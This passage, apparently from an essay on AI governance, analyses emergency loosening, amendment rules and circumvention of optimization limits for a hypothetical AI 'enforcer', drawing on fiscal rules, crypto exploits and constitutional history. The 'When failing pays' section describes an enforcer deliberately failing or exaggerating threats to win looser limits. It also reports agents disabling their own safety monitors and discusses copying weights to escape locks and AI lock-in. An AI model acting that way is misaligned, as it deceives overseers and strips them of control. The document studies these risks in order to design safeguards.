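One of Barrington's suggested designs for such a system would be useful in an emergency. A part that maximizes reward proposes actions, and a separate part, the vetoer, refuses any that carry an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. Key holders could lower q for three days while keeping the vetoer's bans in force, such as those on killing people or creating another AI system. The enforcer would search harder, but among fewer actions. It might also find more loopholes in the bans, which is a reason to test the bans beforehand at the lower q.

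### What economic theory says about unforeseen needs

Economists have studied how much freedom to leave a later decision maker who will know more than the rule's writers but will also be tempted. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) models a person who decides today which spending choices to leave open tomorrow. Tomorrow the person will learn how much they need to spend, but will give too little weight to the future. The model assumes that nobody else can check the need, that needs have an upper limit, and that the person can remove options but cannot arrange payments that depend on what they report.

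The best rule then always includes a cap on spending. If the probability of larger needs doesn't fall off too steeply, the best rule lets the person choose freely below the cap. Stronger temptation calls for a tighter cap. Amador and colleagues apply the same result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do.

If overseers count later harm at half its value, as before, they act as if every need were twice as large. An overseer with a true need of 4 then asks for what an unbiased one would want with a need of 8. If needs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the best cap is the amount that would suit an unbiased overseer with a need of 6⅔, because everyone with a true need above 3⅓ asks for at least that much, and their average need is 6⅔. An overseer with a need of 10 gets too little under this cap, but a higher cap would give even more to overseers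 who were exaggerating.

The emergency objection has support when needs have no upper limit. Amador and colleagues examine a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a need more than x times the smallest one is x to the power −α, so a lower α makes extreme needs more common. If overseers count later harm at half its value, the best rule gives them no freedom when α is 2 or more, and complete freedom when it is below 2. At α = 3, one need in 1,000 is more than ten times the smallest, while at α = 1.5 about one in 32 is. A modest disagreement about how often extreme emergencies occur can therefore reverse the recommendation, and nobody has the data to settle it for an AI enforcer.

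The comparison understates the case for locks in one respect. In the savings model, overspending can at worst use up the budget, whereas a loosened enforcer could cause a catastrophe as large as the one it was meant to stop.

Amador and colleagues assume that nobody can verify a need. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit that reveals the true need exactly, but at a cost. If the audit is cheap enough and worth using at all, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The decision maker chooses freely up to the cap, and if the need is well above it, can request an audit and receive the amount the audit shows to be right.

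For example, suppose the cap is 5, the damage from a wrong setting is half the square of its distance from the true need, and an audit costs 2. An audit is then worthwhile only when the true need exceeds the cap by more than 2. Someone who needs 6 stays at 5, because an audit would cost more than the damage it prevented. Someone who needs 9 gets 9, even if temptation made them want 11. The escape clause also allows a tighter cap, since the cap no longer has to leave room for the largest needs. An enforcer with a well-designed emergency exception could likewise set a stricter baseline than one without.

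Halac and Yared find that when audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only medium-sized needs and allow the largest without an audit. This saves money on audits but lets some people overspend. A rule that examined large loosenings less closely than moderate ones would probably alarm an enforcer's designers. But that rule works only if its makers can commit to outcomes they would later want to change. If they can revise what is allowed after seeing the audit, the cap with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worthwhile.

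Trade agreements have the same structure. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how World Trade Organization members set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but need verification to go above it.

The assumption that audits are perfect is the weakest one for an enforcer. Halac and Yared expect their results to survive small errors, but they note that a sufficiently inaccurate audit only wastes money. An investigation completed a few hours after an attack may well be that inaccurate. Verification also takes time, and an enforcer has the least of it when the need is real. The people who declare an emergency should therefore answer questions of fact that they can check quickly, such as whether two laboratories have identified the same engineered virus.

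### Ways to open the emergency path

Even a good audit can't show the approvers how to respond to a danger nobody imagined. In other work on fiscal rules, Halac and Yared point out that a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock. Parties to a contract can address this problem by using a deliberately broad standard, giving one party an option to use later, requiring renegotiation if circumstances change, or sending disputes to an arbitrator. Some legal doctrines also release the parties when events make the original bargain impossible to perform.

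With most of these tools, the parties agree now to accept a decision that somebody will make later with better information. They still need to say who will decide and by what standard, or whoever is strongest at the time will interpret the agreement to suit themselves. That risk is serious for agreements about advanced AI, because the technology could make one party far more powerful than the rest. An enforcer's lock could leave only the facts of an emergency to be determined later and fix everything else in advance, including how far q may move.

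Pre-approved settings leave the fewest decisions for the emergency itself. In a quiet year, the key holders would review a complete file for a named threat, such as an engineered epidemic. In the emergency, they would only have to confirm that the threat was the one named. The file might not even need a lower q. If the base distribution came from how trained epidemic teams respond, 10% of its plans might work, and the top tenth would then all work if the enforcer ranked them correctly. But attackers can choose a method nobody named, or imitate a named one to get the file activated.

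A separate body with no control over the settings could declare the emergency. In ancient Rome, a consul normally named the dictator who would hold emergency powers, and by custom didn't name himself. For an enforcer, a panel of scientists or judges could decide whether an attack met the agreed definition, and the key holders would then decide how to respond. This prevents the overseers from declaring an emergency to expand their own options, but it adds another group that has to be reachable at any hour.

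Emergency bodies are safer when their powers are narrow. ENS DAO, an organization that runs a naming system for cryptocurrency users, has a council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals. Four of its eight members must agree to cancel one. Even a corrupt majority couldn't use that power to spend the treasury.

Another approach is to require more approvals instead of a delay. The cryptocurrency network Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council, and nine members must approve an emergency action. The Arbitrum DAO tells the council to use this power only for true security emergencies and to publish a full report afterwards.

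The council used it in April 2026, after thieves stole funds from a project called KelpDAO. According to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, the theft took place over a weekend, and the council froze more than $71 million of the proceeds late on Monday with help from law enforcement. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council changed a piece of core software, froze the funds and restored the original software in a single operation. Only ordinary governance can release the money. Nine people can evidently agree on a difficult action within a couple of days and build the return to normal into it.

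With the probabilities used earlier for key holders, a nine-of-twelve quorum is unavailable 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.1% for four-of-five. It also wrongly approves a bad request in a crisis 13% of the time, compared with 26%. The larger group is therefore better in both respects, provided the overseers can find twelve qualified people who don't all depend on the same government. Arbitrum originally required only seven signatures for non-emergency actions. ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP* reviews a proposal to raise that to nine, after which emergency actions would no longer need more signatures than ordinary ones.

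Later review adds a penalty for using an emergency exception without good reason. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, proposes an untested constitution for a world with advanced AI, in which a two-thirds vote in each of two separate bodies can grant one person or AI system emergency authority for 72 hours. Those who vote in favor give up their posts until the outcome is known. Whoever receives the authority can't extend it and must face an inquiry within a day of its end. Assis hasn't specified what should count as an emergency, which is the hardest part.

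Suspending people from their posts is an override cost in the earlier model's sense, but here it falls on the people who approve the loosening, even when they are right. That could make them too reluctant to approve. If each of five key holders is unreachable one time in ten and, when reached, refuses a justified request one time in ten, a path that needs four of the five to approve fails 24% of the time. A fairer rule would suspend only those who approved without completing the required checks.

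### Fiscal escape clauses since 2020

Governments have used emergency exceptions to their own limits for decades, mostly in rules on budget deficits. Halac and Yared note that Germany's exception once applied to any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has covered only natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan to pay back the extra debt. Someone designing a lock for AI safety limits would recommend similar terms.

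In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, the European Union's finance ministers activated the general escape clause in the EU's deficit rules for the first time. The European Commission expected to end it after 2022 but extended it by a year because of the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, so it stayed active for almost four years. After it ended, new rules took effect in April 2024. They kept the ceilings of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt but changed how quickly countries must get back below them. In 2025 the EU let more than a dozen countries exceed the new spending limits to pay for defense.

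Germany's constitution normally limits the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022. In early 2022 it also moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023, partly because the government hadn't adequately explained how the spending related to the pandemic. Near the end of that year, parliament suspended the limit for 2023 as well. The limit applied again in 2024. In March 2025, two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution to exempt defense spending above 1% of GDP and to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund.

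So the limits did return, but slowly, and a permanent loosening soon followed. This resembles Higgs's ratchet, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave European governments a real reason to spend more on defense. The slow return wasn't necessarily abuse either, because the pandemic and the energy crisis lasted for years.

The German exception requires a majority of all members of parliament, which a governing coalition usually has, so the people who wanted to borrow could also approve it. The transfer to the climate fund shows that a power granted for one emergency can be used for another purpose. An enforcer loosened to stop an epidemic might likewise use its stronger search on unrelated violations unless the approved file limited it to that threat. The court enforced the limits of the exception, but it took almost two years. If an enforcer's looser setting lasts three days, a reviewer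 would have to be able to cancel it within hours.

### The Beanstalk theft

In April 2022 a thief used an emergency function to rob Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project that issued a coin meant to hold a steady value. People who owned the project's tokens governed it by voting, and larger holdings carried more votes. The emergency function let them make urgent changes without the full voting period. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that these changes required a 24-hour wait and approval from holders of about two-thirds of the votes.

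The thief submitted a malicious proposal, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan, which lets someone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) report in *SoK* that the loan was worth about $1 billion and gave the thief a two-thirds majority. The thief approved the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan in that one transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the thief's profit at about $76 million.

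The 24-hour wait failed because it applied to the proposal and not to the voters. Anyone could have read the proposal during that day, but they couldn't have seen the majority that was about to approve it. The two-thirds requirement failed because the thief could borrow enough votes for a few seconds. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, calls the flaw previously unknown. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the firm that had audited the code said the version in use differed from the one it had checked, but the developers disputed this.

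Although nobody can borrow an enforcer's signing keys on a lending market, someone could change who holds them just before an emergency vote, for example by dismissing a cautious key holder and appointing a substitute. The device should therefore count only signatures from people, including deputies, who have been on the list of authorized signers for at least, say, 30 days.

When Beanstalk relaunched, it kept a fast way to pass proposals but required people to approve the changes. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) describes a group of seven signers, soon to become nine, five of whom must approve a change. Two-thirds of the votes can still pass a proposal after 24 hours, but the signers may ignore the result if someone has manipulated the distribution of votes. The developers can hold at most four keys, one fewer than they need to act alone. Signers must regularly confirm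 that they still have their keys, and they lose their role if they neglect their duties for two months or two votes.

The signers can also act without a vote in an emergency, as long as they report on it afterwards. If a small fix is enough, they may install it. If the problem is severe and needs large code changes, they pause the system rather than rush out new code.

An enforcer's overseers can't copy this entirely, because pausing an enforcer leaves its attackers free to continue, whereas pausing Beanstalk protects its users' money and Arbitrum's freeze kept stolen funds where they were. The experience of these projects supports a fast way to stop an enforcer more than a fast way to loosen its limit.

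### An emergency request, worked through

In this example, the enforcer is at its baseline of q = 0.1 when the overseers learn that a group is about to release an engineered virus. They ask for q = 0.02 for 72 hours. This would normally require approval from three of the five key holders and a 60-day wait, but on the emergency path four of the five can waive the wait.

The overseers write a file containing the new q, the end time, the threat it applies to, the actions that remain forbidden, and the maximum number of decisions the enforcer may make at the looser setting. A separate panel confirms that the evidence meets the definition of an emergency. The key holders review and sign the file as they would an ordinary request, and the device applies it once a sealed copy is in the public log.

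With the same probabilities as for the ordinary quorum, the path is unavailable 8.1% of the time and wrongly opened 0.05% of the time. The table shows how those figures change under other assumptions. It leaves out the panel, which could stop some bad requests but could also be unavailable.

| Assumption about each key holder | Path unavailable | Path wrongly opened |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable 90% of the time, wrongly approves 10% of the time | 8.1% | 0.05% |
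| Reachable only 70% of the time at short notice | 47% | 0.05% |
| Reachable 70% of the time, with an equally reachable deputy who can sign instead | 6.7% | 0.55% |
| Reachable 90% of the time, wrongly approves 55% of the time in a crisis | 8.1% | 26% |

Deputies solve most of the availability problem, but either of two people can now give each signature a bad request needs. The last row is the most worrying and is the main reason to have a panel check the facts separately.

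The change raises the multiplier 1/q from 10 to 50, so the bound on expected cost rises fivefold. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the maximum chance of catastrophe per decision rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. An enforcer that makes ten decisions an hour would make 720 in 72 hours, so its maximum chance of causing a catastrophe in that time would rise from 0.72% to 3.6%.

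The fivefold figure doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of decisions. If a disaster requires three separate decisions, the multiplier rises from 1,000 to 125,000, or 125 times as much. The file could reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any plan that builds on earlier ones.

Loosening the limit is worthwhile only if the emergency is likely enough to be real. Suppose the virus would kill 50,000 people, one decision will determine whether the enforcer stops it, and the looser limit raises the chance of success from 20% to 100%. If the threat is real, loosening the limit saves 40,000 lives on average. If the enforcer's own catastrophe would kill a million people, the added risk over 720 decisions amounts to up to 28,800 expected deaths. The key holders should therefore approve only if they are at least 72% sure that the emergency is real. Limiting the enforcer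 to 200 decisions cuts the added expected deaths to 8,000 and the required confidence to 20%. In the earlier example, about half of the waivers that an examiner granted were justified. At that rate, only the 200-decision version is worth having.

After 72 hours the device returns to q = 0.1. If the overseers filed an ordinary request on the first day, it couldn't take effect until day 60, which leaves 57 days at the baseline. Twenty consecutive emergency waivers would cover all 60 days and make the waiting period meaningless. One compromise is to let four key holders renew the waiver, but only at half the previous strength each time, with q = 0.04 for the next 72 hours and q = 0.08 for the 72 hours after that. The rising majorities for renewal described earlier would still apply. If the attack lasted more than nine days, the overseers would have to fight it at the baseline until the ordinary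 request took effect.

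## Ways around a lock, and locks that preserve mistakes

Overseers who have used up their emergency waivers while an attack continues will probably look for a way around the lock. They can appoint more agreeable key holders, rewrite the rules, or build a second system that the lock doesn't cover. A lock can also fail by preventing anyone from correcting a limit or mandate that was wrong from the start.

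### Changing the people or the rules

Political leaders who run into a constitutional limit have similar options. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) explains that a leader can stay within the constitution by amending it or obtaining a convenient interpretation, or go outside it by suspending or replacing it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions and had the term limits amended.

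An enforcer's overseers may be able to get around a lock through legal appointments if they wait long enough. Suppose five key holders serve ten-year terms, one term ends every two years, and the overseers choose each successor. Within six years they will have chosen three of the five, enough to lower q below the baseline in the scheme described earlier. Within eight they will have chosen four, enough to change the approval rules. Dividing the appointments among, say, a court, a scientific academy and a partner government would help. The key holders could instead pick their own successors, but a group that chooses its own members can drift too, and outsiders may find it hard to correct.

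*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what the paper calls type shift: officials leave, and the aims of those who remain may change, especially once overwhelming power is within reach. A rival who trusts today's key holders therefore has limited reason to trust that the lock will still hold in ten years.

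People can make a rule ineffective by reinterpreting it, without changing its text. US law requires a president who starts hostilities without Congress's approval to end them within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as hostilities, so the deadline didn't apply. Patell and Guest point to a similar gap in a 2014 war powers bill, which covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day. Overseers could likewise call a loosening a "calibration", or count fifty separately chosen actions as one decision to stay under a cap. The device should therefore check the numbers in a file whatever the overseers call the change, and someone other than the overseers should settle disputes about what the words mean.

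### A second system without the limit

Overseers can compare the cost of overriding a lock with the cost of going around it. Suppose a loosening seems worth 5, the override cost is 6, and building a second system without the lock would cost 4. The overseers would build the second system, even if the override cost rose to 20. If it fell to 3, they would override the lock instead, which would at least require them to collect signatures, wait and publish an entry. So there is little point in raising the override cost above the cost of the easiest way around the lock.

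The easiest way to get a second system is probably to copy the first. Building a new enforcer might take a year, but copying the weights onto other computers could take less than a day. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Changing q in a copy would be easier still, because it is only a setting. The lock should therefore also cover the rules that protect the weights.

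Rival governments would need evidence that the known enforcer obeys its limit and that no unknown enforcer exists. The second is harder to verify. Patell and Guest expect that inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a country to rule out secret data centers, which is far more intrusive than checking one device.

They also suggest that a country could deter itself from cheating by keeping many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the country broke its promise. For an enforcer, running an unlocked copy would count as breaking the promise. But a loss that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer, so the number of chips at stake would have to grow with the economy.

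A second system can also be a successor that the enforcer helps build. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem: a guarantee about one AI system protects little if that system can help create another without it. As a possible solution, they suggest that each system refuse to work on the next unless the next will carry the same guarantee, including the duty to refuse. The guarantee has to pass to every new generation. If each generation preserves it with 95% probability, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Keeping that chance above 90% for twenty generations would require a probability of about 99.5% per generation.

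Quantilizers have a version of this problem that could fail to show up in the public log. Suppose engineers train a model to imitate the enforcer and use the imitation as the base distribution for the enforcer's successor. The first enforcer picks from the top tenth of the actions that its designers trusted. If the successor ranks actions the same way, it picks from the top tenth of that tenth, and a third generation picks from the top thousandth of the original distribution. The log lists q = 0.1 for all three systems, but the multiplier on expected harm has risen from 10 to 1,000. The key holders should therefore require every successor's base distribution to come from the original trusted source.

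Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet make a guarantee persist through many generations, and they are wary of trying. Developers often rely on being able to change an AI system's goals when they discover a mistake, and a system that refuses to help build any successor with different goals would reduce that ability.

### When failing pays

An enforcer whose limits loosen after each failure could gain from failing. It could let an attack through, or exaggerate a threat so that the overseers loosen the limits before an attack happens. Even an enforcer whose only goal is to stop attacks might allow one now so that it can stop many more later.

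For example, suppose attackers try 100 times a year. The enforcer stops 90 of these attempts at the baseline limit and would stop 99 at a looser one. If it deliberately fails once to get the limit loosened, it stops one fewer attempt but then stops nine more in each year at the looser limit.

| How long the looser limit lasts | Extra attacks stopped | Failing pays if the chance of causing a loosening is above |
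|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90 | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 9 | 11% |
| 90 days | 2.2 | 45% |
| 72 hours | 0.07 | Never |

Automatic expiry therefore also removes much of the reason to provoke a loosening, unless the enforcer could use its 72 hours to gain a lasting advantage.

The argument assumes that the enforcer cares about results beyond the current decision, since an enforcer scored only on today's attack loses by letting it succeed. It also assumes that the enforcer can correctly predict how the overseers will react, and can fail in a way that investigators mistake for an honest failure. Designers could try to make the first assumption false by scoring every decision separately, but they might not know what goals the system had learned.

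The optimization limit itself gives some protection. If trained human operators would deliberately let an attack through to gain more power in one case out of 100,000, a quantilizer based on their behavior does so at most once in 10,000 decisions at q = 0.1, and at most once in 1,000 at q = 0.01. Each loosening therefore weakens the protection and makes the enforcer more likely to seek another.

Exaggeration is harder to catch than deliberate failure because it leaves no victims. If the enforcer reports a plot and then stops it, people may never learn how serious it was. The overseers could test for this by having a team carry out harmless activities that look slightly suspicious and counting how often the enforcer calls them grave threats.

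An AI system might also weaken its own safeguards without planning anything of this kind. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety-monitoring systems. The company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An enforcer could damage a lock for either reason, so it should have no permission to change the lock.

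### How long a mistake could last

A sufficiently powerful enforcer could close many of these routes by policing its own overseers, as the night watchman would. But then overseers who found a mistake could not get around the lock to correct it either.

A locked-in mistake could last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They don't claim that people will probably build them.

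The argument starts with digital records, which can last almost indefinitely if computers keep several copies and correct each one to match the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. An institution could store whole AI minds this way and ask them how its founders' goals apply to a new situation.

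The next step is to keep the AI systems that run the institution from drifting from those goals. The institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for each important decision, or ask many systems with different experiences and follow the majority. It could also keep its systems away from ideas that tend to change their values, even if that meant giving up some progress in philosophy.

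Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it begins with uncontested military and economic power, it can use loyal AI systems to detect and suppress threats. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid but are less sure that the known sources of drift are the only ones.

Past governments have fallen to invasion, lost their founders to old age, changed with new technology or faced rebellion. An AI institution wouldn't age, and one with enough power could prevent most of the other causes of change. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to colonize space. Those tasks closely resemble the night watchman's duties. The watchman's designer wants it to prevent lock-in and expects its narrow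 role to help, but an enforcer that can perform those duties could also preserve its own rules.

A limit that is safe enough for a few years may be far too loose for an enforcer that runs indefinitely. At one independent decision a day, the earlier ceiling of 1 catastrophe in 100,000 decisions at q = 0.1 allows up to about a 0.4% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, 31% in a century and 97% in a thousand years. A limit that is too strict also does more damage the longer it lasts, because it keeps letting through attacks that a better setting would have stopped.

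Mistakes in the mandate could be worse, since some would be deliberate concessions. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* accepts that the ASI's founders might have to exempt a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan to win China's support. Such a bargain might be needed to reach an agreement this decade, but it would be strange to enforce it for a million years.

### The night watchman's amendment rule

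The night-watchman essay therefore includes a way to amend the system's duties or retire it altogether. Either step should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule shouldn't name the United States or China, because they might no longer be important in 10 or 100 years. The essay compares naming them to still being bound today by an old treaty that gave the Vatican great power.

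For example, all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment to the United Nations Charter, and its text still lists the Soviet Union and the Republic of China among them.

If the names are left out, somebody has to decide who counts as a major power, and the essay leaves this open. A formula based on population and economic output would update automatically, but countries could merge, split or manipulate their statistics to gain a vote. If an AI enforcer controlled most of the world's military force, old measures of power might matter little. A council could revise the formula every ten years, but its members would need rules of their own.

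Consensus is also a demanding standard. If six major powers would each independently agree to a justified change with probability 0.8, all six would agree only 26% of the time, and at least five would agree 66% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent makes sense for a new duty that would give the enforcer more power over people, but less sense for correcting a duty that has turned out to be harmful, because a major power that benefits from the harm can block the correction.

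For ambiguous cases, the essay suggests a panel of people, AI systems or people with AI assistance. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a panel and follow its likely decision. Simulation would be fast, but it would let the watchman interpret its own limits, which is unwise if the watchman gains from looser ones. A panel outside the watchman's control would be safer.

### How long constitutions last

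Constitutions provide the best record of what happens to rules meant to last. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 national constitutions between 1789 and 2006, with an average lifespan of 17 years. They estimate that half are gone by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 have reached the age of 100.

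Constitutions that are easier to amend last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution's procedures made it to amend, holding other conditions constant. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. These chances are equivalent to constant replacement risks of about 0.7% and 4% a year. A court with the power to interpret the constitution also cut the risk of replacement by about 43%.

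Amending a constitution usually changes it much less than replacing it does. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year with amendments, but only 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. Overseers who can't get a small change to an enforcer's limit might similarly end up with a new system that has a different limit or none.

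Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814 even though parliament has amended it 316 times. One parliament proposes an amendment, and after an election the next must approve it by a two-thirds majority. No amendment may contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit". Norway gradually changed from a constitutional monarchy to a parliamentary democracy under the same document. By contrast, John Locke wrote the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina in 1669 to be unamendable, and they didn't last, the legal scholar Richard Albert tells Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*.

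These figures don't show that an enforcer's lock should be easy to amend, because a constitution can survive by giving up the limit that somebody wanted to remove, as happened when Latin American presidents got their term limits lifted. A lock that overseers amended after every attack might last for a century without restraining anybody.

The statistics are also open to dispute. Countries with flexible constitutions differ from others in many ways, and ease of amendment is hard to measure. In a later paper, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's habit of amending its constitution predicted change better than its formal rules did. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that such work mixes democracies with dictatorships and counts trivial amendments the same as important ones. In 94 democracies, he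 found fewer significant amendments where the rules were stricter, though lenient rules didn't guarantee such amendments. The overall averages for constitutional lifespans may mislead too, since Albert puts the average in democracies at 43 years.

Constitutions differ from a superintelligent enforcer mainly in that they depend on people. Elkins and colleagues point out that a court has no army, so a constitution restrains a leader only if enough citizens and officials will resist together. When a rigid constitution no longer suits a country, they can stop defending it. A superintelligent enforcer might keep applying a rule that almost everyone had come to oppose. The historical record therefore probably understates how long a rigid lock could last under such an enforcer, though it is a better guide to weaker locks that governments can still get around.

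### What to leave open, and to whom

One compromise is to make some rules harder to change than others. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, recommend making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and giving extra protection to a small core. They warn that when rules are too rigid, frustrated politicians may attack the courts or scrap the whole constitution. Tiers can also fail if they protect the wrong provisions or if their wording lets a would-be autocrat avoid the harder procedure.

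Under the US Constitution, most amendments need the support of three-quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. By the same principle, if an enforcer's rules forbid it to disable a particular country's defenses, that country should have to approve any exception. The limit on q protects everyone the enforcer might harm, which is a good reason to include key holders from countries that didn't build it.

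| Part of the rules | Who must agree to change it |
|---|---|
| Program repairs that don't raise the ceiling on harm | Four of five key holders |
| The baseline limit | Four of five key holders, in two votes a year apart |
| A ban that protects a particular country | Four of five key holders and that country |
| Removal of a duty from the mandate | Five of six major powers |
| A new duty, or a change to this table | All six major powers |

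An independent reviewer would have to confirm that a proposed repair belongs in the first row, since overseers would have an obvious reason to describe a loosening as a repair.

Some rules, such as the fixed minimum for q proposed earlier, should still be impossible to change for a while. But a permanent minimum could prove wrong, for instance if a better base distribution made lower values safe. Designers could therefore build the unchangeable part of the program into a device that stops working after ten years. The overseers would then have to replace the device openly, and could reconsider the minimum with all the key holders.

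The enforcer's whole charter could also have an end date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive at any one time would be dead by then. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A fixed end date would give people a regular occasion for both.

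The effect of an end date depends on what happens if the powers can't agree on a new charter. If the enforcer shuts down, the country with the strongest army can demand concessions in exchange for signing. If the enforcer continues unchanged, any power that likes the current terms can refuse to negotiate. A commenter on the night-watchman essay made a similar point, that once war is no longer a last resort, negotiations depend heavily on what replaces it.

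One answer is to keep the enforcer running at its baseline with only its core duties, and let four of the six powers amend the charter until they reach a new agreement. With the probabilities used above, four or more would support a justified change about 90% of the time. No single power could then preserve a mistake indefinitely by refusing to sign. But a power that expects to be in the minority in nineteen years may not agree to the enforcer in the first place.
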